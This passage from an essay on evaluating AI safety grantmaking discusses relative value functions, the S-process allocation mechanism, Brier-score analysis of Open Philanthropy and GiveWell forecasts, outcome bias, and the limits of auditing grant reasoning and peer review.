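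The exercise took between 2.6 and 4.9 hours per grant. Sempere thought that, at this rate, the equivalent of half to two full-time staff could cover all the grants in effective altruism. He recommended quick comparisons for minor decisions, but for important decisions he recommended explicit models of how a grant has its effect, because readers can check the steps.

In his own sketch of such a model, he assigned a 12% chance to someone building human-level AI before 2030, a 30% chance to this happening in Britain, and a 90% chance to DeepMind then being the builder. He assumed that the Oxford researchers' work would raise the chance of a good outcome from 50% to 55%. He reported a reduction in risk of about 0.081 percentage points, but 0.12 × 0.3 × 0.9 × 0.05 is 0.00162, or 0.162 percentage points, which is twice as much. Readers can find this error because he wrote out the inputs, which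 they could not do if he had only judged one grant to be worth 3.3 times another.

### Relative value functions

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, which ran both experiments and develops Squiggle, later proposed relative value functions to track the uncertainty that two items share. Each function is a small program that takes the names of two items and returns a probability distribution for the ratio of their values.

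The institute uses money to show why relative value functions are needed. Suppose an analyst thinks that $1 is worth between 0.001 and 100 minutes of healthy life to an average person, and that $5 is worth between 0.005 and 500 minutes. If the analyst treats these ranges as independent, $5 appears to be worth between 0.0015 and 17,000 times as much as $1, with more than a one-in-three chance that $1 is worth more. A relative value function draws a random value for a dollar, as a Monte Carlo model does, but uses the same draw for both sums. The uncertainty about what money is worth then cancels out, and the ratio stays close to 5.

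The program would use the same draw for the value of the deception test for both teams developing it. Specialists in different fields could write separate functions and join them through any item that appears in both. Two funders who disagree about whether policy work matters more than technical research may still agree on the ratios within each field.

Whoever writes the function has to supply the correlations, and a wrong correlation can make a ratio look far more certain than it is. A function that draws one value for each item also cannot produce contradictory ratios. This is convenient, but it hides the contradictions that the app exposed, even when the writer's judgement is no better than before.

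Ratios are hard to interpret when a grant might have done nothing or caused harm. Dividing by a value close to zero gives a very large number, and a ratio of 2 could describe two good grants or two harmful ones. The function can instead return both items' values as a pair and leave the division until later.

### The S-process

The main use of comparative judgement in AI safety funding is the S-process (the "S" stands for "simulation"). According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Andrew Critch, Jaan Tallinn and Oliver Habryka developed it. Evaluators, called recommenders, read the applications and estimate how much good each additional dollar given to an applicant would do. In the 2021 version, a recommender entered three numbers for each applicant: the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would be useless, and the curvature of the line between them.

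The funder makes similar estimates of the value of deferring to each recommender, and these determine how much money each recommender directs. In the 2021 version, the software then went through the recommenders in turn, each time giving $1,000 to the applicant that recommender thought would do the most good with it, given the money already allocated. These choices depend only on the ratios between a recommender's numbers, so doubling all of them would change nothing.

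Suppose a recommender called Ana directs $300,000. She values the first dollar to a research group at 10, and the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line to zero at $400,000. She values the first dollar to a policy group at 5, falling in the same way to zero at $200,000. The research group gets the first $200,000, at which point its next dollar is also worth 5. The software then divides the remaining $100,000 equally, so the research group ends with $250,000 and the policy group with $50,000.

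Ben now joins the example. He directs $100,000, cares only about the policy group, and gives it the full amount. The policy group's next dollar is then worth only 2.5 to Ana, so she gives all her money to the research group. Her allocation to the policy group falls from $50,000 to zero, although her opinion of it has not changed.

The example also shows that one enthusiastic recommender is enough to get an applicant funded. In the 2025 round, the fund balanced this with a simulated recommender whose estimates were the average of everyone's, weighted equally.

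According to the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, that round had twelve human recommenders. Six were on the Main Track, three on a Freedom Track concerned with concentrations of authority, and three on a Fairness Track concerned with empowering the disempowered. The round recommended well over the $10 million to $20 million the fund had expected, and about 86% of the money was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area*. The tracks often put very different amounts into the same organisation:

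| Applicant | Main | Freedom | Fairness | Simulated average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Machine Intelligence Research Institute | $46,000 | $1,561,000 | $0 | $0 |
| PIBBSS | $12,000 | $1,002,000 | $0 | $0 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure | $1,245,000 | $26,000 | $0 | $40,000 |
| FAR AI | $63,000 | $10,000 | $170,000 | $676,000 |
| METR | $192,000 | $265,000 | $15,000 | $76,000 |

Of the 88 recommendations the fund listed, only nine had money from all three tracks, and 33 had money from just one. A small allocation may only mean that somebody else had already met the need, so these figures don't necessarily show that the tracks disagreed.

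Zvi Mowshowitz (2025) writes in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* that, as a Freedom Track recommender, he gave low priority to training new researchers, partly because he expected others to fund it. MATS, which trains AI safety researchers, received $289,000 from the Main Track and nothing from the Freedom Track. An outsider cannot tell how much the lack of Freedom Track funding was due to a low opinion of MATS.

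Mowshowitz calls the process "highly time constrained". He worked well beyond the required hours in both 2024 and 2025, but could not seriously investigate every promising application and had to rely heavily on rules of thumb. In 2021 he struggled to find enough worthy applicants, so he mainly had to decide whether an organisation was good enough to fund at all. By 2025 there were more good applications than the round could support, and the recommenders' rough judgements of relative value mattered more.

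He also objects to donors who consider only what the next dollar would do. To them, an organisation that protects its best work and leaves its least important project short of money will look worse than one that puts its best work at risk. Estimates of how quickly the value of each extra dollar falls can also distort allocations. If the cut-off for funding is 5 and an applicant's first dollar is worth 10, the applicant gets $100,000 when the value falls in a straight line to zero at $200,000, but $200,000 when it reaches zero at $400,000. Applicants therefore gain by persuading recommenders that they could use a lot of money.

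Once recommenders have entered their estimates, the Survival and Flourishing Fund can run them again with a different budget. In *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2025 S-Process Round*, it simulated an extra $5 million to show other donors where more money might go. For 2026, the fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million, and added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement. It warns applicants that the recommenders change between rounds and may have different opinions, so an applicant's rank depends partly on who the recommenders are.

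### Agreement among people who share information

The participants in the second experiment agreed more after their discussion, but they had all read the same briefing on the grants, and some complained that it contained opinions. Sempere, who wrote the briefing, treated their agreement as weak evidence of accuracy. The participants might have learned from whoever knew most about each grant or given in to social pressure.

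Recommenders in the S-process share even more, since they read the same applications and revise their numbers after talking to one another. More than 95% of the applications evaluated in past rounds had already won a smaller, faster grant from people whom Tallinn or an adviser to the fund had chosen. Three of the nine recommenders named publicly in 2025 had also served in 2024, as the Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* shows, so even separate rounds that reach the same conclusion are not independent.

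Shared assumptions limit how much extra raters can help. Suppose six people each estimate the natural logarithm of a ratio with an error whose standard deviation is 2, and half the variance of that error comes from assumptions they all share. Averaging their answers reduces the standard deviation only to 1.53, which means an error of a factor of about 4.6 in the ratio. If their errors were independent, the factor would be 2.3. If discussion removed every disagreement but left the shared assumptions in place, the factor would still be 4.1.

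As a test, Sempere suggested having a separate group make its own estimates without seeing the first group's answers. Leech proposed keeping the scores from before a discussion and using them to allocate some of the money. A reader of the first experiment, citing research on scientific reviewing, raised the concern that people who tell each other their views may give more weight to criticism than to praise, and so fund more cautiously.

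None of these checks compares a ratio with an observable result, because no event shows that one grant was worth ten times another. The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute suggests having a panel judge some of the pairs later and scoring the earlier estimates against its verdicts. These scores would measure how well an evaluator predicts the panel, so an evaluator would score better by sharing the panel's mistaken assumptions.

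## Scoring grantmakers' recorded forecasts

Observable events can settle narrower questions about a grant, such as whether the grantee hired two researchers by July. A funder that writes down probabilities for many such events before making its grants can later check them against what happened. Open Philanthropy's *Internal Forecasts* dates the organisation's first experiments with this practice to early 2016. That October, Muehlhauser (2016), then mainly responsible for improving the organisation's forecasting, wrote in *Efforts to Improve the Accuracy of Our Judgments and Forecasts* that it was encouraging staff to make predictions but doing little to ensure that anyone could measure them later.

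### From a write-up to a dashboard

*How Accurate Are Our Predictions?* (Prieto, 2022) describes Open Philanthropy's regular procedure for recording and scoring forecasts and reports the results up to then. The grant investigator, the staff member who recommends a grant, writes an internal case for it that has an optional section for forecasts. Each forecast has a probability, an event and a date. One investigator gave a 70% chance that a grantee would have staff in at least two European countries besides the UK by January 2018. Another gave an 80% chance that Open Philanthropy would want to renew the grant.

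Once the organisation approves the grant, the forecasts go into a database. If the grant comes up for renewal, the investigator scores them then, because she is already finding out how the work went. Otherwise she scores them when they fall due. She marks each one true, false or not assessed.

The scores then go into a dashboard for each investigator and team. It groups forecasts by stated probability and plots how often the events in each group happened. If the events an investigator thought 65% to 75% likely happened only 40% of the time, she can see that she was overconfident in that range.

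Write-ups contained three to eight forecasts, with little difference between programme areas. Investigators made most forecasts in seconds or minutes. By 16 March 2022 they had made 2,850, of which 1,345 were ready for scoring, and they had marked 743 of those as true or false.

### Calibration, resolution and the Brier score

Most people are overconfident until they practise. According to Muehlhauser, statements that untrained people make with 90% confidence might be true only 70% of the time, but a few hours of practice on factual questions can largely correct this.

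Forecasts can be well calibrated without being useful. If half the statements on a list are true, someone who assigns 50% to each is perfectly calibrated, but her answers give no information about which statements to believe. She lacks resolution, which is how well a forecaster's probabilities separate events that happen from those that don't.

The Brier score combines calibration and resolution. It is the average squared difference between each probability *p* and its outcome *y*, where *y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not:

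Brier score = (1/n) × Σ (p − y)²

A perfect forecaster gets a Brier score of 0, and someone who always says 50% gets 0.25. Forecasters get their best expected score by reporting what they believe. If an investigator believes an event is 70% likely and says so, her expected score is 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. If she says 90% to sound more certain, it worsens to 0.7 × 0.1² + 0.3 × 0.9² = 0.25.

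After grouping forecasts by probability, an analyst can split the score into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − resolution + base-rate uncertainty

Miscalibration is the average squared gap between the stated probabilities and how often the events in each group happened. Resolution is the average squared gap between each group's frequency and the overall frequency, or base rate. Base-rate uncertainty is b × (1 − b), where b is the base rate, and it is the score a forecaster would get by stating the base rate every time. Prieto (2022), in *How accurate are Open Phil's predictions?*, gave the organisation's figures:

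0.004 − 0.037 + 0.250 = 0.217

The miscalibration is so small that removing it would improve the score only to 0.213. Resolution is much weaker than calibration, at 0.037 out of a possible 0.250. An investigator would achieve the same resolution by sorting the events into two equal groups, where 69% of events happened in one and 31% in the other.

Muehlhauser thought this gap arose because people can become calibrated by reflecting on the limits of their knowledge, but have to gather information about each event to achieve good resolution. Prieto was unsure whether better resolution would be worth the investigators' time. One reader suggested that the investigators might also be choosing events they felt especially unsure about. A third of the scored forecasts were between 40% and 60%, which would fit that explanation.

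It is hard to tell from other forecasters' scores whether 0.217 is good. Untrained participants in the first year of the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament, scored 0.21, and the community on the forecasting site Metaculus averaged 0.150. But both groups answered different questions and could revise their forecasts, while Open Philanthropy's investigators made each forecast once.

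About a quarter of the individual forecasts scored worse than 0.25. That does not by itself show poor forecasting, since even a calibrated forecaster who always says 70% will score worse than 0.25 on 30% of her forecasts. Prieto saw no sign that accuracy was improving over time. Three-quarters of the organisation's programme areas scored better than 0.25, but he did not publish the scores by area, so outsiders cannot tell how well investigators predicted the results of AI safety grants.

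### Where the forecasts went wrong

The published counts allow a closer check. Each group in the table includes its upper limit, so a forecast of exactly 20% belongs to the 10–20% group.

| Stated probability | True | False | Share true |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0–10% | 5 | 39 | 11% |
| 10–20% | 10 | 32 | 24% |
| 20–30% | 20 | 53 | 27% |
| 30–40% | 24 | 36 | 40% |
| 40–50% | 69 | 82 | 46% |
| 50–60% | 64 | 36 | 64% |
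| 60–70% | 86 | 44 | 66% |
| 70–80% | 65 | 29 | 69% |
| 80–90% | 34 | 7 | 83% |
| 90–100% | 5 | 3 | 63% |

The clearest failure is in the top group, where investigators were more than 90% confident but only five of eight events happened. Because a group this small gives an uncertain estimate, the dashboard shows a 90% interval around each frequency. The calculation first treats every frequency from 0 to 100% as equally likely, then updates on the results. With T true forecasts and F false ones, this gives a Beta(T + 1, F + 1) distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion.

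For the top group this is Beta(6, 4). Its mean is 60%, and 90% of its probability lies between about 34% and 83%. Even this wide interval excludes every probability the investigators stated. If each event had been 95% likely and all were independent, three or more of the eight would have failed about 0.6% of the time.

Still, the finding depends on very few cases. If investigators had scored just one of the three failures as true, the interval would have extended to about 90%. If all eight events had happened, it would have run from 72% to 99%, too wide to distinguish a slightly overconfident investigator from an excellent one.

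Prieto considered the organisation reasonably well calibrated apart from this group and possibly the 70–80% group. A reader thought this too generous. The results leaned towards overconfidence in the two lowest and three highest groups, and although most of these errors could be chance, together they were decent evidence of a general bias. In the lowest group, the average forecast was 6%, but 11% of the events happened. This is also overconfidence, because a 6% chance that something will happen is a 94% chance that it won't.

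Prieto agreed this was a good point and reported three checks. When he combined the forecasts into two groups, above and below 50%, both leaned towards overconfidence, but their intervals still included perfect calibration. An overconfidence measure that Metaculus uses was 0.175, where values between 0 and 1 indicate overconfidence, but he did not know how to calculate an interval for it. He also fitted a line to the ten groups, where a slope of 1 would indicate perfect calibration and a lower slope overconfidence. The 95% interval for the slope was 0.772 to 0.996, which he considered stronger evidence of overconfidence than the other two checks.

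That line gave the eight forecasts in the top group as much weight as the 151 between 40% and 50%. Another suggestion in the discussion was to treat all 743 forecasts as separate points. Doing this with the published counts, and placing each forecast at the midpoint of its group, gives a slope of about 0.84 with a 95% interval from about 0.7 to 1, so investigators were probably a little overconfident overall.

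It is harder to tell whether the grantmakers were also too optimistic about their grantees, because only 2% of their forecasts were about something bad happening, too few to compare with the rest.

Forecasts of more distant events were roughly as accurate as forecasts of nearer ones. This is only weak reassurance for speculative grants, because 49% of the forecasts had a horizon of two years or less and only 13% had one of four years or more. Prieto suspected that investigators avoided distant events that looked too hard to predict. Accuracy falls with distance in the Good Judgment Project, where the organisers choose the questions, but tends to rise on PredictionBook, a site where users choose their own.

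Coefficient Giving says its grantmakers still often make probabilistic predictions about grants, but it does not appear to have published any scores since 2022. In March 2026 it closed its Forecasting Fund, which paid for forecasting work by other organisations.

### GiveWell's forecasts

GiveWell funds more conventional grants, mostly in global health, so its forecasts show how the method works when results are easier to measure. It too was recording forecasts by 2016, but in 2017 it had not decided how often or how thoroughly to revisit them (GiveWell 2017), and it did not collect them in a database until 2023.

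GiveWell's *Making Predictions about Our Grants* (2024) reports that 198 of 660 forecasts made between 2021 and 2023 had resolved. As with Open Philanthropy's forecasts, events that GiveWell thought unlikely happened slightly more often than it expected, and likely ones slightly less often. Forecasts in the 10–20% group averaged 17%, but 25% of the events happened. GiveWell called its score reasonable but did not give a figure.

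Its staff found it more useful to learn that they and their grantees were often too optimistic about timelines, and that some forecasts came due before anyone had produced the information needed to score them. In January 2022, for example, GiveWell funded dispensers that let people chlorinate their drinking water. It gave a 60% chance that in April 2023 it would estimate the dispensers to be at least six to eight times as cost-effective as giving people cash. By then there was too little new data to update the estimate, so nobody could score the forecast.

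That forecast concerned one of the most important facts about the grant. GiveWell's *Looking Back to Give Better* (2026) later reported that only about a third as many people as expected were using the dispensers. An average of only the forecasts that resolved on time would not have reflected this shortfall.

GiveWell planned to repeat the analysis every year and began posting some of its questions on Metaculus so that outsiders could make their own forecasts. Its later self-evaluation posts cover its annual figures and a survey of grantees but don't include a second review of its forecasts.

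### Investigators who grade themselves

At Open Philanthropy, the investigator who makes a forecast usually chooses the question and later decides whether the forecast came true. The investigator is also the organisation's main contact with the grantee, so often nobody else knows the answer. Prieto warned that investigators might unconsciously pick events that are easy to predict or resolve ambiguous cases in their own favour.

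Even infrequent generous scoring could matter. Calling a failed 70% forecast true improves its score from 0.49 to 0.09. Scoring about 60 forecasts this generously, 8% of those scored, would account for the organisation's entire advantage over 0.25. There is no evidence that investigators did this, but the published data cannot rule it out.

Grant investigators also have a reason to overstate their confidence, because their forecasts appear in the document their colleagues use to decide whether to approve the grant. One reader suggested that this might explain the poor results for forecasts above 90%. The Brier score encourages honest probabilities only if investigators care more about their score in two years than about getting the grant approved now.

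Another reader proposed that a colleague read the write-up and choose the questions, so that investigators could not avoid the important or difficult ones. Open Philanthropy was trying something similar, but Prieto expected it to be hard to expand. A colleague needs a lot of background to write a good question, investigators have little time to explain it, and much of the information is confidential. Outsiders could also harm the organisation's relationship with grantees by pressing them for answers.

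Missing scores are a separate problem. Of the 1,345 forecasts ready for scoring, 602 had no true or false result. Investigators had marked 115 as not assessed because the wording was vague, checking would have taken too long, or a condition in the forecast was never met. The other 487 were overdue, many because the grant was still active and might be renewed.

To overturn the headline result, the overdue forecasts would need an average Brier score of about 0.30, which is worse than saying 50% every time. That would bring the overall average to 0.25. A smaller bias is quite possible, but its direction is unclear. Active grants may be going better than average, which would make the overdue forecasts more likely to come true, but a forecast may also be overdue because the work is late.

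### Accurate forecasts about worthless grants

Most published examples concern milestones, such as hiring staff or finding a hundred groups to fund. Reaching a milestone does not show that the grant did any good, or that the grantee needed the money to reach it. A funder could pay 50 organisations to write reports that nobody needs, give each an 80% chance of finishing on time, and see exactly 40 do so. Its forecasts would be perfectly calibrated, with a Brier score of 0.16, even though it had wasted all its money.

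Prieto also pointed out that the score gives every forecast equal weight, even though an event's probability has no connection to its importance. An investigator who is right in nine forecasts about hiring and wrong about whether the research is sound will look like a good forecaster. He worried that people would aim for good scores instead of good grants, and reported that some staff saw little value in writing forecasts unconnected to decisions.

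Stating a milestone forecast as a number removes ambiguity, since "seems likely" might mean 55% to the investigator and 90% to the person approving the grant. Writing the forecast down also prevents the investigator from later thinking she had expected less of a disappointing grantee than she did. If her 80% forecasts come true only half the time, the people approving her grants have a reason to discount her next forecast.

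### Testing forecasts of rare hits

To test a speculative portfolio, a funder would have to forecast the hits themselves. In the earlier example of a $100,000 grant for a test that detects deception by AI systems, the expected-value model used a 1% chance that leading AI companies would adopt the test. The funder can eventually score that forecast, but will never be able to observe whether adoption lowered the risk of catastrophe by one in a million, or whether somebody else had an 80% chance of developing the test anyway.

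Even forecasts about adoption would yield little information for a long time. Suppose a funder gives each of 20 grants a 1% chance of success, and none succeeds. The dashboard's method would give Beta(1, 21), with a 90% interval from 0.2% to 13%, so the funder could not tell whether its grants had a 1% or a 10% chance. If every grant kept failing, the funder would need about 300 resolved forecasts before the interval excluded 1%. With 50 such grants a year and ten years for each to succeed, that would take 16 years. It would take longer if many of the grants depended on the same premise, because their failures would not be independent evidence.

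Over six years, Open Philanthropy's investigators made only 44 scored forecasts with a probability of 10% or below. Those forecasts contributed about a quarter of the total resolution across all scored forecasts, so investigators had some ability to recognise unlikely events. But this set of forecasts combines probabilities of 1% and 10%, a difference that would change a grant's expected value tenfold.

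The Brier score works poorly for long shots. If a funder gives 20 grants a 5% chance each and one is a hit, its score is (0.95² + 19 × 0.05²) ÷ 20, or 0.0475. If all 20 fail, its score is 0.05², or 0.0025. Lower scores are better, so the funder scores much better when every grant fails, because a rare success counts as a large forecasting error.

The score also does little to penalize exaggerated odds for rare events. Giving a 1% chance to an event whose true chance is 0.1% adds (0.01 − 0.001)², or 0.000081, to the expected score. Giving a 59% chance to a fair coin landing heads adds 0.0081, a hundred times as much, although it overstates the probability by only 18%. Under a logarithmic score, which uses the logarithm of the probability given to whatever happened, the penalty for the coin error would be only about two and a half times the penalty for the rare-event error. A logarithmic score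 would therefore suit rare events better, but it would not make up for the lack of resolved forecasts.

A funder could instead make one forecast for the whole portfolio. If twenty independent grants each have a 5% chance of producing a hit, the chance of at least one hit is 64%, and a probability in that range is easier to test. But each portfolio yields only one result, so the funder would need dozens of portfolios to learn whether its forecasts were calibrated. Prieto wondered whether investigators should spend less time on individual grants and more on broad strategy questions, which would also yield few results to check forecasts against.

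Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, looked for evidence from past forecasts made at least ten years ahead and found it difficult to learn much of value. Many of the forecasts were too vague to score. For example, a forecast from 1964 was that "reliable weather forecasts" would be in use between 1972 and 1988, but it didn't specify how accurate they had to be. Others were precise, but the data needed to check them were missing or contradictory. Forecasters had rarely stated probabilities, and there was usually no simple baseline, such as extending a past trend, for judging how difficult the predictions had been.

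The psychologist Philip Tetlock avoided most of these problems in his studies of expert political judgement, which included questions up to 25 years ahead. But when he published his main results in 2005, only a few of the ten-year forecasts had come due, so his "long-term" category mostly covered three to five years. More evidence from the longer forecasts did not appear until 2023.

Tetlock also chose questions that anyone could score, such as whether a country's defence spending would rise. Muehlhauser wrote that most of Open Philanthropy's questions were imprecise, because the factors that mattered most to a grant were impossible or impractical to state precisely. A forecast that an AI safety researcher will publish two papers, for example, is easy to score but barely tests the case for the grant. A forecast that the research will prove important tests that case much more directly, but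 somebody has to judge whether it came true.

Some of the largest assumptions behind a portfolio allow only one forecast each. In 2016, Open Philanthropy's work on AI risk relied partly on an estimated 10% chance that a particular kind of technology would arrive within 20 years. If it arrives in time, the result will favour a 50% forecast over a 10% forecast by five to one. If it doesn't, the result will favour the 10% forecast by only 1.8 to one, and nobody can confirm that until 2036.

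## Judging the reasoning behind a grant instead of its outcome

An evaluator who cannot wait years for enough forecasts to resolve can ask whether a grant was a sensible decision given what the funder knew at the time.

Even 20 failures in a row are weak evidence against a funder that expects most of its grants to fail, and a single failure is far weaker evidence. If a donor thinks each grant's chance of being a hit is equally likely to be 5% or 1%, one failure lowers the probability that it is 5% only from 50% to 49%. But the donor can examine the funder's reasons from the start.

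### Outcome bias

Outcome bias is the tendency to judge a decision by its result even when the result adds nothing to what the judge knows about the choice. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) demonstrated it in five experiments.

In the first experiment, 20 students rated decisions in 15 medical cases from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one case, a physician went ahead with a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from the operation. The average rating was 0.85 when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died. Seven of the eight students who were asked afterwards said that outcomes should not count, but their ratings also favored decisions that turned out well.

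The students might have suspected that the physician knew more than they did, so another experiment used gambles settled by a fair roulette wheel. A man chose between $200 for certain and an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, participants rated the choice to gamble 7.5 when he won and −6.5 when he lost. They rated the safe choice 15.1 if the gamble would have lost, but 9.3 if it would have won. Funders could face the same unfair criticism when an applicant they rejected succeeds elsewhere.

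The bias also affects whom people trust with later decisions. In the fifth experiment, students imagined a classmate choosing card decks for both of them. When the classmate began with a deck of unknown composition and won twice, 13 of 29 students became more willing to let the classmate choose again, and 1 became less willing. When the classmate lost twice, 3 of 29 became more willing and 12 became less willing.

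Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people online, each shown only one outcome. The average rating was 1.78 after a success and 0.68 after a death. Even among the 44 participants who thought outcomes should not count, the averages were 1.71 and 0.96.

Most of the online participants thought that outcomes should count, and sometimes they should. As Baron and Hershey pointed out, a bad result can be a clue to what the decision-maker knew, if the judge doesn't already know. The results of a series of similar decisions can also reveal the odds. A donor therefore has some reason to consider a grant's outcome if she sees only a one-line description of the grant, and less reason if she can see everything the funder saw.

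### How an audit would run

An audit of reasoning would start from a write-up dated before the result, together with the application and any references the funder relied on. A reader who does not know what happened would then answer the same questions about each grant:

- How often do similar projects succeed, and did the funder take this into account?
- Who else might have paid for the work?
- What reservations did the funder have, and what outweighed them?
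- How could the grant do harm?
- What would have led the funder to refuse, or to stop paying later?

In a small field, it is hard to keep readers from knowing how grants turned out. Anyone who knows that Robert Miles became a well-known AI safety YouTuber will struggle to judge an early grant for his videos fairly. An auditor could choose recent grants or recruit readers from neighbouring fields. Removing names would also help, but the case for a grant to an individual often depends on that person's record, so readers would lose important evidence.

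The auditor should also include rejected applications, because otherwise readers would see only cases that had already persuaded the funder. The auditor should hide which applications the funder accepted. Readers should write down their answers before discussing them, and learn the results only afterwards.

### The April 2019 write-ups

The Long-Term Future Fund's *April 2019* (2019) write-ups show the kind of evidence such an audit could use. They cover 21 grants totaling $875,150. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the fund who also helped develop the S-process, wrote the longest. He said he had tried to give his real reasons, even when other arguments would have been easier to defend in public.

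The table applies the questions to three grants. The first went to the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, and the second to AI Safety Camp, which brings new researchers together to work on projects. Habryka wrote up both. The third went to Shahar Avin, a researcher on AI strategy. Another manager, Matt Wage, explained that grant in two sentences.

| Question | CFAR, $150,000 | AI Safety Camp, $25,000 | Shahar Avin, $40,000 |
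|---|---|---|---|
| Past success | Valuable workshops, but organisations tend to get worse when early staff leave | Good reports from participants, but unclear whether past camps had significant results | Good past work |
| Other funders | CFAR had skipped its usual fundraiser and might have to lay off staff | Another grant programme had considered it | Not discussed |
| Reservations | Founders gone, and staff less interested in the introductory workshops | Habryka did not know the organisers well | None given |
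| Possible harm | Not discussed | Conflict between participants, or talented people put off the field | Not discussed |
| What would change the decision | Habryka planned to study CFAR's future before the next round | He wanted more contact with the organisers before any renewal | Not discussed |

A reader can dispute Habryka's case for CFAR, for instance by arguing that the departure of all the founding staff should have counted for more. Avin's grant may have been just as good a decision, but its write-up gives the reader almost nothing to assess. The managers said the length of each write-up depended on how much time they had, so a short one is weak evidence of careless thinking.

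Even the long write-ups have gaps. Habryka thought that Alex Turner's research on limiting the side effects of AI systems was very unlikely to make much progress on the core problems. He recommended $30,000 anyway because he admired how Turner worked and researchers he trusted were excited by the research. He did not name those researchers or give their arguments, so an auditor could not check their judgement, on which the grant partly depended.

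None of the managers gave a numerical chance of success for any grant. Habryka came closest to using a base rate when he noted that two earlier tools similar to a new forecasting platform had struggled to attract users.

Habryka was candid about conflicts of interest. One grant of $20,000 went to a researcher who lived in the same group house as him, and Habryka admitted that he had seen no externally verifiable evidence of the man's competence. This candour helps an auditor but does not make the decision good.

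The write-ups also rarely include the views of the less enthusiastic managers. The managers voted independently and then discussed the grants until they agreed, and the one most enthusiastic about a grant usually wrote it up.

Later grants left much less reasoning to audit. The fund made 34 grants in 2020 and 263 in the year to March 2023. Its managers mostly worked on it for 3 to 10 hours a week. According to the fund's chair at the time, most applications went to only one manager by default, usually with the chair as a second check, and active discussion between managers had declined. She had stopped requiring detailed public reports and allowed some grants to go unreported, because she thought making more good grants mattered more than explaining them.

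### Whether experts can recognise a good case

An audit is useful only if its readers can tell good reasoning from bad. The closest large body of evidence on whether they can comes from scientific grant review, where experts judge proposals before anyone knows the results.

Pier, Brauer and colleagues simulated the review process of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, in *Low agreement among reviewers evaluating the same NIH grant applications* (2018). They gave the same 25 applications to 43 reviewers and found no agreement about the applications' quality in either the scores or the written critiques. An application's evaluation seemed to depend more on who reviewed it than on the research it proposed.

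Discussion made reviewers agree more, but only within their own panel. Carnes and Pier (2017), in *Studying NIH Grant Peer Review*, measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Alpha was 0.08 among individual reviewers and 0.67 within panels after discussion, but −0.05 between panels. An auditor who let one group of readers talk until they agreed could therefore mistake their consensus for a reliable verdict.

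Danielle Li and Leila Agha (2015) compared the review scores of a very large number of NIH grants with the publications, citations and patents that followed. Grants with better scores produced more on average. This seems to contradict the finding that reviewers do not agree, because scores that depended only on the reviewer could not predict anything about the research.

Averaging explains part of the difference. Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, studied 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. Their measure of reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between applications. For a single review, this was between 0.18 and 0.29. If *r* is the reliability of one review, the reliability of an average of *k* reviews is:

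*kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

At the funder with the least reliable reviews, *r* was 0.18 and applications had about 4.6 reviews each, so the average review score had a reliability of about 0.50. To reach 0.75, a common standard for good reliability, that funder would need 14 reviewers per application.

Averaging reviewers' scores helps only if the scores share some information about quality, and they share less when the applications are close in quality. Suppose two reviewers' scores have a correlation of 0.25 across all applications, and quality and errors both follow bell curves. Among the best fifth of applications, quality varies much less but the errors stay the same size, so the correlation falls to about 0.07. UW–Madison, where the researchers behind the simulation worked, similarly reported that scores could not distinguish among the proposals left after the weaker ones were gone.

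A relationship this weak is easy to miss in a study of 25 applications, but it can show up clearly across thousands of grants, especially when researchers use panel averages instead of individual scores. Even then, it may not help much in choosing between two grants. *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity* reaches a more pessimistic conclusion on the same question.

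Reviewers may agree more easily about weak applications than strong ones, though chance could explain much of the difference. In *The Influence of Peer Reviewer Expertise on the Evaluation of Research Funding*, pairs of reviewers agreed on whether an application was good enough to fund for 81–82% of the poorer applications but only 33–35% of the top-scoring ones. Expertise made little difference. If two reviewers each approved a random fifth of applications, the second would reject 80% of those the first rejected but approve only 20% of those the first approved.

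The NIH reviewers were each consistent in their own scoring, but they differed in how they translated the number of weaknesses into a score (Hamilton 2018, *Reviewers of NIH grants cannot distinguish the good from the great*). An audit should therefore publish its readers' answers to each question, because an overall mark would not show whether they disagreed about the facts or only about how harshly to grade.

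### Objections to judging the reasoning

A funder's written reasons may not be its real ones. Grantmakers can leave out embarrassing motives, and they may be unaware of others. In the card experiment, some students denied that winning or losing was relevant even though it seemed to have affected their answers. Audits could make this worse by rewarding grantmakers who write persuasively.

An auditor can partly test a grantmaker's stated reasons against later decisions. Habryka recommended $70,000 of the $150,000 that the forecasting site Metaculus had requested, largely because nobody worked on the project full-time. He said he could imagine strongly recommending the full amount if Metaculus found a competent person to lead the project. If it had found one and he had still refused the full amount without giving a new reason, an auditor could doubt that staffing had been his real concern. Comparing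 accepted and rejected applications could also reveal a preference for friends that no single write-up would show.

Another objection is that a reader who shares the funder's assumptions will approve its mistakes. In the April 2019 round, manager Alex Zhu recommended $30,000 each for three independent researchers and wrote that researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) would assess their work. MIRI received $50,000 in the same round and belonged to the same small community. Its researchers may have been well qualified, but they were unlikely to question that community's basic ideas about AI safety.

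Readers from outside the community could do this, but they might reject every grant because they doubt that advanced AI is dangerous. The auditor can ask them to assess that premise separately and then judge whether each grant would make sense if the premise were true.

The hardest objection to answer is that a method that never uses outcomes cannot be shown to work. Funders would have to record the readers' judgements, wait, and check whether the grants with better reasoning achieved more, as Li and Agha did. They would then be using outcomes to test the audit across many grants, but not to judge any single grant.

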